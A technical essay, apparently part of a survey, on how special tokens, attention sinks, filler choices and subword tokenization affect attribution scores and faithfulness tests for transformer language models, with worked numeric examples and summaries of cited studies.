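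Voita and colleagues' averaging method may exaggerate the effect. For every translated token, they divided each source token's relevance by the total relevance of the source. Suppose the source supplies 10 per cent of the relevance for one word, including 8 points from the end-of-sentence token, and 90 per cent for another word, including 9 points from that token. Over both words, the token supplied 17 of the 100 points that came from the source. But its share was 80 per cent for the first word and 10 per cent for the second, and averaging these gives 45 per cent because both words count equally. Attention to the end-of-sentence token tends to be high for words that, like the first, depend little on the source.

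The models also differed in language pair and training data, so part of the disagreement may reflect real differences between the models. Computing both measures on one model would help, especially if the relevance scores were split into the part that passes directly from the end-of-sentence position to the decoder and the part that goes through other words first.

### Relevance rules for current models

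For current generative models, researchers mostly use AttnLRP, a version of relevance propagation that Reduan Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (Allouche and Keshet, 2026) sets out its rules and applies them to models that take images or audio, including MiniCPM-o 4.5. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) gives the rule for activation functions.

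| Part of the model | How relevance passes back |
|---|---|
| Linear layer | In proportion to signed contributions, with a small constant to avoid dividing by almost zero |
| Activation function | Unchanged |
| Attention weights times value vectors | In proportion to each product, half to the weight and half to the value vector |
| Softmax | $R_i = x_i\,(R'_i - \alpha_i \sum_k R'_k)$ |
| Normalisation | Unchanged |

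In the softmax rule, $R'_i$ is the relevance of attention weight $\alpha_i$, and $R_i$ is the relevance that passes to comparison score $x_i$.

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* notes that early versions of these methods for transformers left out the feedforward networks. Such versions would miss how these networks help form attention sinks.

Unlike methods that hold attention weights fixed, AttnLRP gives a no-op sink credit for keeping a head quiet. Suppose the head with five tokens has a total relevance of 1. Half goes to the value vectors and half to the attention weights. The sink's weight gets 0.325, and the content tokens' weights share 0.175. The softmax rule then gives the sink's comparison score

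$$5 \times (0.325 - 0.974 \times 0.5) \approx -0.81$$

The negative sign is correct here because a higher comparison score for the sink would reduce the head's output. The content tokens' comparison scores are zero, so those scores receive no attribution.

However, the softmax step changed the total relevance from 0.5 to −0.81. AttnLRP leaves out the constant term of its approximation. Allouche and Keshet state that this omission preserves the total, but it does not in this step.

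The relevance scores also depend on an arbitrary choice of zero for the comparison scores. Adding 1 to all five comparison scores would leave every attention weight unchanged, but the relevance of the sink's comparison score would change from −0.81 to −0.97, and that of each content token's from 0 to 0.04. This is an example of Sundararajan and colleagues' objection that networks computing the same function can get different relevance scores.

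AttnLRP depends on zero because it is close to gradient times input. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes relevance as the input multiplied by a gradient with modified rules for some layers, so computing it takes a single backward pass. AttnLRP therefore avoids the path near the zero baseline that causes trouble for integrated gradients, but zero remains the reference point at each multiplication.

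Special tokens can also affect relevance totals for groups of tokens. Allouche and Keshet divide the input into perceptual tokens, which come from an image or a sound, and textual tokens. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, the perceptual tokens received 10 per cent of the relevance. BOS and any chat markers count as textual tokens. A separate total for them would show how much of the other 90 per cent went to the user's question.

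## Excluding special tokens and testing explanations by deletion

Many researchers deal with special tokens by leaving them out of the explanation. They do this in four ways, which can give the words different scores and even a different order:

- keep the special tokens in place and perturb only the other tokens;
- score every token, then hide the special tokens' scores;
- hide those scores and rescale the others to the original total;
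- delete the special tokens from the input before running the model.

Suppose an input consists of a special token and two words, A and B. Word B adds 3 to the output on its own. Word A adds 4, but only if the special token is present. If $s$, $a$ and $b$ are 1 when a token is present and 0 when it is absent, the output is

$$F = 4sa + 3b$$

The full input gives 7 and an empty input gives 0. The special token and A add 4 only when both are present, so Shapley values assign 2 to each.

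| Procedure | Special token | A | B | Sum of displayed scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score every token | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Keep the special token fixed | not scored | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Hide its score | hidden | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Hide its score and rescale | hidden | 2.8 | 4.2 | 7 |
| Delete it from the input | absent | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Keeping the special token fixed moves A ahead of B, because A no longer shares credit with the special token. Completeness still holds, but the baseline now contains the special token, so the word scores add up to the output on the full input minus the output on the special token alone.

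Hiding the score keeps the words in the same order but breaks completeness, because 2 of the 7 points are missing. Rescaling makes the displayed scores add up to 7 again, but A's 2.8 does not correspond to any change in the output.

After the special token is deleted, the scores satisfy completeness for a different input, whose output is only 3. A's score falls to 0, although A affects the output when the model runs normally. Deletion can also ruin the model's predictions, as it did in the small model that Barbero and colleagues trained with BOS always first. A BERT classifier that predicts from [CLS] cannot work without that token.

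To find out what the text contributed, it is usually best to keep the special tokens fixed, because the model always receives them in normal use.

### What rescaling does to small differences

Suppose BOS has 0.90 of the total score and the other tokens share 0.10. Rescaling the others to sum to one multiplies each of their scores by ten. Two words with scores of 0.012 and 0.010 go to 0.12 and 0.10, so the difference between them grows from 0.002 to 0.02. If the scores come from random sampling and vary by 0.002 from run to run, that noise also grows to 0.02. The difference is no more reliable, but it looks much larger on a heat map. In another text, where BOS has 0.50, the factor would be only two, so the rescaled scores of the two texts are not comparable.

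Rescaling can reverse the ranking if scores can be negative. If BOS scores 1.2 and the total is 1, the other tokens sum to −0.2. Dividing their scores by −0.2 turns evidence for the answer into evidence against it. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) avoid this by setting negative scores to zero before they rescale. Their method traces influence through the model's own earlier sentences, and they argue that negative scores would make the results unstable. As a result, their explanations cannot show which parts of a prompt counted against an answer.

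A deletion test will usually not detect a problem with rescaling. In *Explaining Pre-Trained Language Models with Attribution Scores*, Zhou, Adel and colleagues (2024) rescaled attention weights over the task text, excluding the words of the prompt template. They then masked tokens in order of score, from none of the text to all of it. Because attention weights are never negative, rescaling them doesn't change this order, so the test gives the same result with or without rescaling. In 20 examples inspected from each dataset, they also found that a single token could still receive a very high attention score. They suggest that such a token encodes information about the whole sentence. It could also be an attention sink on an ordinary token, which excluding special tokens would not remove.

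### Skip lists for special tokens and punctuation

Some studies publish a skip list of the tokens they exclude. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's explanation of its answer depends on the same input tokens as the answer. They scored tokens with integrated gradients and with LIME, a perturbation method that fits a simple linear model to the outputs on many randomly masked copies of the input. Their skip list for Llama 3.1 and 3.2 contains BOS, the markers before and after each speaker's label, the end-of-turn marker, a newline marker and an arrow token. They kept these tokens fixed during perturbation and left them out when comparing the answer's scores with the explanation's.

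Including BOS would make this comparison misleading. Suppose BOS has a score of 0.9 for both the answer and the explanation, and the remaining 0.1 falls on a different word in each case. The cosine similarity of the two sets of scores is 0.99 with BOS and 0 without it, so including BOS hides that the answer and the explanation depend on different words.

An appendix to the paper states that the main experiments kept punctuation and common function words, because their contribution "may still reflect the model's learned reasoning behavior". But the main text lists punctuation among the excluded tokens, so it is unclear whether the results include it. The reason for keeping punctuation is sound, since a question mark can change how the model should respond to a sentence.

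Excluding special tokens did not make the attribution methods agree. Admoni and colleagues had LIME and integrated gradients each rank five explanations by how well they matched the answer. The two methods picked the same best explanation about 20 per cent of the time and shared about 60 per cent of their top three. The researchers call this moderate agreement, but two random rankings of five items would agree just as often.

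Chrabąszcz, Lorenc and Seweryn (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models*, also dropped punctuation. They worked with Polish texts and argued that word scores that include punctuation could be less faithful to the meaning of the text. Faithfulness usually refers to the model's computation instead. If a review classifier relies on exclamation marks, an explanation that excludes them omits a cause of its predictions. Dropping punctuation still suited their goal of finding the most important words.

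A list of special tokens can also miss a sink, such as the full stop in one of Ferrando and Costa-jussà's translation models, so it is safer to measure value vectors as well.

Software can make these choices hard to see. SHAP's documentation describes a text masker that hides tokens according to a given tokenizer. Its settings cover the tokenizer, the mask token, the collapsing of mask tokens and the output format. There is no setting that lists tokens to keep fixed, so a user cannot tell from the settings alone how the masker treats [CLS] or BOS. A user can learn more from the scores, because a token that the software never hides should score exactly zero in every text. Captum has a similar class that represents a text as a list of tokens, each either present or absent. If the tokenizer adds BOS, it is scored like the other tokens unless the user leaves it out.

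### When a special token belongs in the explanation

*A Primer in BERTology* warns against conclusions that ignore special tokens when the model uses them. This is the main objection to excluding them, and the example with A and B illustrates it. A reader who sees only the two words' scores will not learn that A has no effect without the special token.

One reply is that special tokens in a fixed format are the same for every text, so they cannot explain why a classifier sorts two medical notes into different categories. Keeping them fixed also does not require assuming that they are irrelevant, because the effect of each word is measured with them present.

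This reply is good if the question is which parts of the text mattered, but inadequate if the question is how the model works, for example why an attention head produces little output. It also does not justify hiding the special tokens' scores after computing them, because a special token's score may include credit that it shares with a word. It would be safer to score the words with the special tokens held fixed, and to report the special tokens' total separately.

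Chat-format tokens are different because they can vary between prompts. The same sentence can appear in the system instructions or in the user's turn, and developers train chat models to treat the two differently. If someone asks why a model obeyed an instruction, the marker that identifies it as a system instruction may be part of the correct answer. A direct test is to change only the marker and measure how much the output changes.

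The marker that opens the assistant's turn helps explain why a model replies to the user's text instead of continuing it. But if two prompts have identical markers in the same places, the markers cannot explain why the model responds to them differently.

### How special tokens distort deletion tests

Most deletion tests remove a fixed share of the tokens, and special tokens can take up much of that share. A one-turn chat prompt for Llama 3 contains at least six special tokens: BOS, two markers around the user's label, an end-of-turn marker, and two markers around the assistant's label. If a test removes the five highest-ranked tokens from a 100-token prompt, and four of them are special tokens, it removes only one token of the text.

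A method that ranks the text tokens in the same order but skips special tokens would have five text tokens removed, so the two methods could get very different results. The problem shrinks as the test removes more tokens. If it removed 20, the same four special tokens would still leave room for 16 text tokens.

Removing a sink can also have a large or small effect for reasons unrelated to the text. In the small model that depended on BOS, deleting BOS would cause a large fall in the output, so any method that ranked it first would appear to work, even if it ranked the words at random. In Llama 3.1 8B, the next token largely takes over as the sink when BOS is removed and the loss rises only slightly, so the same ranking would appear to start with an unimportant token.

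The result also depends on the filler. Consider again the attention head with one sink and four irrelevant content tokens, and suppose that all the value vectors point the same way. The head's output changes as follows:

| What happens to the sink | Length of the head's output |
|---|---|
| It stays in place | 0.075 |
| The test removes it completely | 1 |
| A zero vector replaces it | 0.8 |
| Another token that acts as a sink replaces it | 0.075 |

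If the layer has no bias terms, a zero vector has a zero key and a zero value, so it takes a fifth of the attention and adds nothing to the output. A filler that also acts as a sink leaves the output unchanged, so the test would show no effect.

Such a filler can also make irrelevant text look important. Suppose a head gives 95 per cent of its attention to one relevant word, which has a comparison score of 8. The rest goes to a sink with a score of 5 and 20 irrelevant tokens with scores of 0. If the test replaces the 20 irrelevant tokens with fillers that each score 5, as the sink does, the relevant word's weight falls to 49 per cent. The output may change considerably, even though the test removed nothing that the head was using.

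*Jacobian Scopes* avoids BOS and EOS as fillers because they can act as attention sinks. One version of its deletion test replaces tokens with the embedding of a padding token but leaves attention to those positions on. But Qwen2.5 uses the same token for padding and EOS, so the filler for the Qwen models is still EOS.

The best method depended on the filler. When Gemma 3 4B translated German, integrated gradients scored best with zero vectors, but with padding it tied for the worst score apart from random deletion. On the same task with Gemma 3 1B, deleting random tokens had 29 per cent of the effect of the best method with zero vectors and 82 per cent with padding, so the padding tokens themselves probably did much of the damage.

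Walker and Ewetz make the opposite choice and replace deleted sentences with EOS tokens. They use the same filler in two of their attribution methods, and their baseline for integrated gradients is the EOS embedding. Sharing a filler with the test could give a method an unfair advantage, but their results show no clear sign of this. On mathematics problems with Llama 3 8B, the two methods that use EOS as filler scored 0.221 and 0.222, where lower is better. ReAGent scored slightly better, at 0.218, even though it fills gaps with words that another language model predicts.

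Their other test, which needs no filler, inserts irrelevant sentences into the mathematics problems and measures how many of the original sentences receive roughly an equal share of the attribution. On Llama 3 3B, integrated gradients scored 0.635, while the two methods that replace sentences with EOS scored 0.420 and 0.483, where higher is better. On the deletion test, where lower is better, those two methods had done slightly better, scoring 0.213 and 0.208 against 0.229 for integrated gradients. The test with irrelevant sentences also has a weakness, because it assumes that the model uses every original sentence about equally and ignores the inserted ones.

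### Controlling how much of the input remains

Some newer tests delete tokens at random, based on their scores. The sufficiency test keeps each token's embedding with a probability equal to the token's score and otherwise replaces it with zeros. The deletion test instead removes the token with that probability. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that the sufficiency test favours methods that give tokens high scores on average, because more of the text is kept.

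They measured the effect on film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B. Grad-ELLM is their own method, which combines gradients with a version of attention.

| Source of the scores | Expected number of words kept | Sufficiency (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention weights | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random numbers | 80 | 0.132 |

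Random numbers beat every method except Grad-ELLM, simply because they kept the most words. Huang and Chan correct this by raising every score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average over all $m$ tokens equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, the scores 0.81, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.01 would keep about one token out of four on average. With $\alpha = 0.5$ they become 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, which would keep 1.6 tokens on average without changing the order of the tokens. The researchers repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and measure the area under the curve.

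After this correction, random numbers had the worst average sufficiency on both Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. In the deletion results for one model, however, attention weights, Value Zeroing and ReAGent all did slightly worse than random numbers on average. On the other model, the best method scored 0.520 and random numbers scored 0.499. Huang and Chan note that most methods beat random numbers only when $\pi$ is above 0.5. They do not know whether this is because the tasks need a lot of context or because the methods rank the most important words badly.

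Grad-ELLM had the best average in the deletion test on both models, but on one of them its lead depends on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions. Scores on BoolQ were as high as 2.4, because removing part of the input changed the output more than replacing the whole input with zeros. On the other four datasets, Grad-ELLM averaged 0.55 and Value Zeroing 0.57 for that model.

Setting a target for how many tokens remain does not determine which ones remain. If BOS has a score close to 1 and each of 99 words has a score of 0.01, setting $\pi$ to 0.5 raises each word's probability to about 0.49, but the deletion test still removes BOS almost every time. It would be better to keep the special tokens fixed and apply the target only to the rest of the text.

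Huang and Chan also propose a version of the test that freezes the attention weights at their original values. In the five-token head, zeroing the sink's value vector with the weights frozen would reduce the output from 0.075 to 0.026, whereas replacing the sink with a zero vector and recomputing attention raises it to 0.8. Like other methods that hold attention weights fixed, the frozen version does not measure how a no-op sink affects where the head attends.

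### Measuring bias on meaningless text

Another way to find artefacts is to explain a model's predictions on text that contains no useful information. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, created three sets of artificial 20-token texts and labelled the texts at random. One set mixed the words "table" and "the" with full stops, another contained only full stops and commas, and the third contained different punctuation marks in random order. No token or position could predict the label, so none should regularly come out as the most important.

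The researchers fine-tuned BERT and ModernBERT, a successor released in 2024, on 8,000 texts from each set, using ten random seeds. They then applied six attribution methods to 1,000 test texts and recorded the position and identity of the highest-scoring token in each text. They computed scores for [CLS] and [SEP] but ignored those scores, so the results show which biases remain after excluding special tokens.

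To measure position bias, they compared the distribution $P$ of the winning positions with a uniform distribution $U$, in which every position wins equally often. They used the Jensen–Shannon distance:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,U) = \sqrt{\tfrac12 \sum_i P_i \log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac12 \sum_i U_i \log_2\frac{U_i}{M_i}}, \qquad M_i = \frac{P_i + U_i}{2}$$

The distance is 0 if all positions win equally often. With 20 positions, it is about 0.92 if the same one always wins. The plain gradient had much more position bias than integrated gradients in most cases:

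| Artificial text | Plain gradient, BERT | Plain gradient, ModernBERT | Integrated gradients, BERT | Integrated gradients, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "table", "the" and full stops | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Full stops and commas | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Different punctuation marks | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.04 |

In ModernBERT, the plain gradient strongly favoured the first token of texts made of full stops and commas. This token is next to [CLS], so hiding the score of [CLS] may only have moved readers' attention to its neighbour.

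Kamp and colleagues measured lexical bias, a preference for particular tokens, in the same way. Averaged over the six methods, it was higher in ModernBERT than in BERT on all three sets. ModernBERT's position bias was lower than BERT's on two sets and equal on the third. Lexical bias is hard to compare across the sets because the maximum distance depends on the number of different tokens. With only full stops and commas, that maximum is about 0.56.

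Standard tests of faithfulness did not detect these biases. On the set of different punctuation marks, the plain gradient and most of the other methods scored about zero for both sufficiency and deletion. The models had learned nothing useful, so removing tokens hardly changed their predictions, whichever tokens the method chose.

The measure does not prove that a biased method is wrong. A model trained on random labels may be more sensitive to its first position, in which case a gradient that highlights that position would be correct. Kamp and colleagues argue that the methods must cause some of the bias, because different methods gave different results for the same model. They also found that the method that differed most from the others had the highest position bias in all six combinations of model and dataset. But attribution methods measure different things, so an unusual result could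 still be correct.

The biases were smaller when the models had something to learn. Kamp and colleagues trained both models to recognise statements about causes, and both did so almost perfectly. Each text combined three sentences, either all causal or all non-causal, and the researchers tested every order. A method that always ranks the same sentence as most important should therefore choose the first, second and third positions equally often. For ModernBERT on the causal texts, the distance from this ideal was 0.01 with LIME and 0.11 with SHAP, out of a possible 0.68. BERT's explanations leaned slightly towards the last sentence.

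The same design could measure the bias towards special tokens directly if researchers included [CLS] and [SEP] in the count and recorded how often each had the highest score.

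## How words are split and how the model rebuilds them

Even after special tokens are excluded, scores can be confusing because many words reach the model in several pieces. Tokenizers choose these pieces mainly by frequency, so a piece such as ##lm in "ailments" need not mean anything. Generative models combine the pieces in their early layers, mostly at the word's last piece. The piece with the highest score can therefore depend on which layer a method uses to compute its scores.

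### Byte-pair encoding on a tiny corpus

Byte-pair encoding (BPE), the most common method in recent language models, builds its vocabulary from a sample of text. It starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly joins the two neighbours that occur together most often. Suppose the sample contains "he" three times, "her" five times, "tea" twice, "ten" once and "teach" four times. The letters h and e are neighbours in "he" and "her", which makes eight occurrences, more than any other pair. The first four merges are:

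| Merge | Pair | Occurrences | New vocabulary entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | h + e | 8 | he |
| 2 | t + e | 7 | te |
| 3 | te + a | 6 | tea |
| 4 | he + r | 5 | her |

To split a new word, the tokenizer applies these merges in the same order. "Teacher" becomes tea, c and her, although its meaningful parts are "teach" and "-er". Two more merges would add "teach" to the vocabulary, but "teacher" would still not contain it as a piece, because an earlier merge would already have joined the h to the e.

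Real vocabularies are far larger. Llama 3 has about 128,000 entries and OpenAI's GPT-4o has about 200,000 (Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens, 2025, *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation*). Common words then get their own entry, and the arbitrary splits that merging produces mostly affect rarer words.

### WordPiece and Unigram

BERT uses WordPiece, which also merges pairs but ranks them differently. It divides a pair's frequency by the frequencies of its parts, a rule that *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) gives as

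$$\text{score}(a,b) = \frac{\text{freq}(ab)}{\text{freq}(a)\,\text{freq}(b)}$$

WordPiece counts a letter inside a word separately from the same letter at the start of a word. In the tiny sample, c and h each occur four times inside a word, always together, so their score is 4/(4 × 4) = 0.25. The pair h and e scores 8/(8 × 15), or about 0.07, because e is common. WordPiece would therefore begin by joining c and h, whereas BPE begins by joining h and e.

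WordPiece also splits new words differently. It first divides the text at spaces and punctuation, as *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (2020) describes, and then works through each word from left to right, always taking the longest vocabulary entry that fits. With "teach" in its vocabulary, it would split "teacher" into teach followed by the entries that cover "er". BERT's split of "ailments" starts with ai, so its vocabulary cannot have an entry for "ail" at the start of a word.

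The Unigram method works in the opposite direction. It starts with a large vocabulary and repeatedly removes the entries whose removal least worsens a simple probability model of the text. That model gives every entry a probability, and the tokenizer normally picks the split with the highest product. Suppose "teach" has probability 0.001, "er" 0.01, "tea" 0.001, "c" 0.002 and "her" 0.005. The product is 0.00001 for "teach" and "er", and 0.00000001 for "tea", "c" and "her", so the tokenizer picks the two meaningful parts, whose product is a thousand times higher. Unigram uses no grammatical rules, and this split wins because it has fewer pieces and they are probable.

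### Spaces, bytes and spelling

Many tokenizers attach the space before a word to the word. GPT-2's tokenizer leaves a single leading space on each word, and SentencePiece, a program that can run either BPE or Unigram, treats spaces as ordinary characters. One reason is that a tokenizer cannot restore the original text exactly if it discards spaces. *SentencePiece* (2018) gives the example of several spaces in a row, which older formats could not represent.

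As a result, "doctor" after a space and "doctor" after an opening bracket can be different tokens with different embeddings, or one may be a single token and the other several pieces. Software that hides the space marker makes them look the same on a heat map. (The space also affects how to calculate the probability of a generated word.)

Rare characters may be missing from a tokenizer's vocabulary. Many tokenizers then split them into bytes, the units in which computers store text. A Chinese character usually takes three bytes, compared with one for a basic Latin letter, so it can become three tokens. Each token has its own score, but none can be displayed as text on its own.

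Languages differ in how many tokens they need for the same text. Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) ran the tokenizer of Alibaba's Qwen3 on the same sentences in 111 languages in *Defragmenting Language Models*. Odia, spoken in eastern India, needed about ten times as many tokens as English, although the number of characters was similar. Hindi needed more than four times as many. A heat map that highlights the ten highest-scoring tokens can therefore cover ten words in English but perhaps only one or two in Odia.

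Capital letters also affect how a word is split, because the tokenizer treats upper and lower case as different characters. Llama 2 splits "Hawaii" into two pieces and "hawaii" into four. Llama 3 splits "unbelievably" into un, belie and vably, but splits "UNBELIEVABLY" into six pieces. A less common spelling can also produce more pieces. Wegmann and colleagues suggest that "doing" might be one token while "doin" is split into do and in.

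### When a piece carries meaning

*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Llama 2, whose tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which is "north" or "east". Suppose a developer checks a hiring model for gender bias and sees a high score on the "he" in "northeastern". If the software hides spaces, the developer could mistake this piece for the pronoun, which in Llama 2 is a different vocabulary entry that includes a leading space.

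Other splits come closer to a word's meaningful parts but still don't match them. Pawar, Apte and colleagues (2025) point out in *Broken Words, Broken Performance* that Mistral's tokenizer splits "genders" into "g" and "enders". A linguist would separate only the final "s". In an example from Garí Soler and colleagues, BERT splits "tomfoolery" into "tom", "##fo", "##ole" and "##ry", so no piece contains "fool".

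Tokenizers sometimes split a word in the right place. Truong, Otmakhova and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting subword tokenization*, studied 2,089 English words with a negative prefix or suffix, such as "unintended". The best tokenizer, T5's, kept the negative prefix or suffix as a separate piece in only about 75 per cent of them. For "anticlinal", a term from geology, BERT and T5 produced "anti", "clin" and "al". GPT-2 and GPT-4 produced "antic", "l" and "inal", and Llama 2 split the prefix, producing "ant" and "ic".

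The models nevertheless recognised most of the negations. Smaller models exceeded 93 per cent accuracy after fine-tuning. For the larger ones, Truong and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between splitting a negated word correctly and answering correctly. Adding a hyphen, as in "un-intended", improved the splits and the accuracy of all three large models. But a hyphen also makes the prefix easier to notice, so the gain in accuracy may not come from the better split.

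Two further tests suggest that the models use the whole word. Truong and colleagues attached negative and neutral affixes to invented words such as "roagly". Accuracy on the negative affixes was fairly low, even though the tokenizers kept the affixes intact, and most errors involved ambiguous affixes such as "a-" and "re-". They also tested Flan-T5 on 330 real words that have a piece resembling a negative affix but no negative meaning, and it was right 96 per cent of the time. So a piece such as "un" can contribute a negation, but its contribution depends on the pieces around it. The study measured answers, not attribution scores, so it does not establish that "un" would receive a high score when a model relies on the negation.

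Turkish offers clearer cases, because its words are often a stem followed by a chain of regular suffixes. *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale* (Altinok, 2026) illustrates a good split with "evlerimizden" ("from our houses"), whose pieces are ev (house), ##ler (plural), ##imiz (our) and ##den (from). A score on ##imiz would at least apply to a unit that has a meaning. The example doesn't show, however, that a trained model uses ##imiz to represent "our".

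Altinok summarises earlier experiments on Turkish that measured accuracy on language tasks and had mixed results. In one 2023 study, a tokenizer that kept suffixes whole brought small but consistent gains. In another that year, a tokenizer based on word structure was slightly less accurate than BPE and WordPiece. A 2024 study found that adding grammatical tags generally reduced accuracy, partly because it made the inputs longer.

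Splitting may also make a model less accurate. Pawar and colleagues gave each text a penalty that was higher when the model was worse at predicting the pieces of split words. In 17 of 28 combinations of model and task, the penalties were significantly higher for texts the model got wrong. Pawar and colleagues call bad tokenization a "weak cause" of errors, but even that may be too strong, because rare words are both more likely to be split and harder to understand. In BERT and similar models, Garí Soler and colleagues found that split words often had worse representations than whole words, but split nouns with several meanings had better ones.

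### How early layers rebuild words

When the pieces of a word mean little on their own, the model has to recover the word from their combination. Researchers call this detokenization, a term Nelson Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022. In a generative model, the last piece is the first position that can attend to the whole word.

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested whether the last piece of a split word comes to represent the whole word. They took that piece's vector from one layer of Llama 2 7B and inserted it as a single input token into a new prompt, which asked the model to repeat the word twice. With vectors from the best layers, between the fifth and seventh, the model wrote out the full word in 64 per cent of cases. For 77 per cent of words, it succeeded with a vector from at least one layer. The model may have rebuilt a word even when the test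 failed, because the vector may have been in a form that the model could not read as an input.

In words with two pieces, attention from the last piece to the first was high in the first two or three layers and then fell by up to 90 per cent. Much of the rest of the rebuilding happens in the feedforward networks. Kaplan and colleagues split ordinary words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing", then removed the few feedforward outputs that resembled the whole word. The share of words they could recover from the last piece fell from 85 to 18 per cent, while removing the same number of random outputs had little effect.

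Feucht and colleagues found that the vector at a word's last piece also loses information about the pieces themselves. They trained simple classifiers to read the current and preceding tokens from the vectors in each layer of two Llama models. Accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers at the last piece of a word, but not at other positions. The vector at "astern" seems to lose information about that piece as it comes to represent "northeastern", though the information could still be there in a form that a simple classifier cannot read.

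A model can rebuild a word in stages. Mehta and colleagues describe the name "Layla", which is split into L, ay and la. After the first layer, the model has assembled "Lay" at the second piece, and by the fifth layer it has assembled the full name at the last piece. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) studies some of this process from the learned weights alone, without running the model.

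### Locating the step that joins the pieces

The most precise causal evidence comes from *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026). Busigin and Pinter took English words that Llama 2 7B normally reads as one token and split them artificially. If the model rebuilds a split word successfully, the resulting vector should resemble the one it computes for the unsplit word. They measured this resemblance as the cosine between the two vectors near the end of the network.

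Some splits worked much better than others. The pieces po and or reached a cosine of 0.91 with "poor", but err and or reached only 0.48 with "error". Busigin and Pinter then ran the model on err and or, replaced one component's output at the last piece with its output from the run on po and or, and let the model finish. If that component transmits the identity of the first piece, the final vector should move towards "poor". They calculated how much of the gap the replacement closed:

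$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{c_{\text{patched}} - c_{\text{failed}}}{c_{\text{successful}} - c_{\text{failed}}}$$

Each $c$ is the cosine similarity to the unsplit word from the successful run. Replacing the attention output in layer 1 (the second layer, since Busigin and Pinter count from zero) raised the average from 0.44 to 0.69, closing 53 per cent of the gap to the successful runs' average of 0.91. No other single component had as large an effect.

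Early attention also moves information between ordinary words, so a repeat of the experiment used pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat". Because these pairs have no single-token version, it needed a slightly different measure. The replacement closed 50.8 per cent of the gap for split words and 6.2 per cent for ordinary word pairs. On that measure, layer 1 attention matters about eight times as much when the two tokens form one word.

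Attention brings in the earlier piece of a word, and the feedforward network combines it with the last piece. For pairs that share their first piece, such as splits of "folder" and "food" that both begin with "fo", replacing the attention output closed 1 per cent of the gap, while replacing the feedforward output in the same layer closed 53 per cent.

Words split into more pieces take more layers to rebuild, though not in proportion. Two-piece words were mostly joined by layer 2 and six-piece words by layer 6, with the middle pieces passing information along. Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in all twelve models they tested. For two-piece words, the process took one to five layers in models with rotary position encoding, as in Llama, and five to ten in models that learn a separate vector for each position, as in GPT-2.

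The model can also fail to rebuild a word from its pieces. When "advanced" was split into "ad" and "vanced", the model's predictions were almost the same as after the single token "advanced". But when it was split into "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had begun a new word such as "draft" or "diet".

Busigin and Pinter's method cannot test words that have no single-token version, which include most of the words that tokenizers split in practice. Kaplan and colleagues tested such words but described the mechanism in less detail. Both studies used generative models. In BERT, every piece can attend to every other, so there is no comparable reason to expect the result at the last piece.

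### Why two scores for one word can both be right

An attribution method can compute scores for the input embeddings or for the vectors in a middle layer. Suppose the two pieces of a word have embeddings $e_1 = 1$ and $e_2 = 1$, treated as single numbers. The early layers leave the first position unchanged and combine both pieces at the second:

$$h_1 = e_1, \qquad h_2 = 3e_1 + e_2, \qquad F = h_2$$

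The output $F$ is 4. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients on the embeddings gives the first piece 3 and the last piece 1. On the middle-layer vectors, it gives the first piece 0 and the last piece 4. Both results satisfy completeness. The embedding scores show which part of the input the output depends on, and the middle-layer scores show where the model holds that information by the middle layer.

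In a real example, the words "poor" and "error" are both split so that the last piece is "or", which means only the first piece can distinguish them at the embeddings. A few layers later, most of the difference is in the vector at "or". Busigin and Pinter measured this change directly by replacing the vector at the first position instead of the last. At the input, this closed most of the gap in every model, but in models with rotary encoding the effect had mostly disappeared by layer 2 or 3.

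They did not calculate attribution scores, so the prediction that the top-scoring piece will change with depth is an inference from the mechanism. Running one method at several layers would be a simple test. Until then, if a gradient map highlights "err" and a map of middle-layer attention highlights "or", the disagreement is not enough to conclude that one of them is wrong. Adding up the pieces' scores removes the disagreement in the toy example, where the word scores 4 either way. In a real model the totals may still differ, because by the middle layers each vector also contains information from neighbouring words.

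### Separating the number of pieces from the text

When a change to a word alters its score, the cause may be the new text or the new number of pieces. This problem arises in *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues, 2026), which studies whether capital letters attract attention. In Qwen2.5 7B, writing the key phrase of a text in capitals raised its share of attention by 2.06 percentage points, and alternating capitals, as in "tArGeT", raised it by 2.77 points. But such changes usually split words into more pieces, and according to an appendix, the researchers added up the attention on all the pieces of the phrase, so the extra pieces alone could have raised its share.

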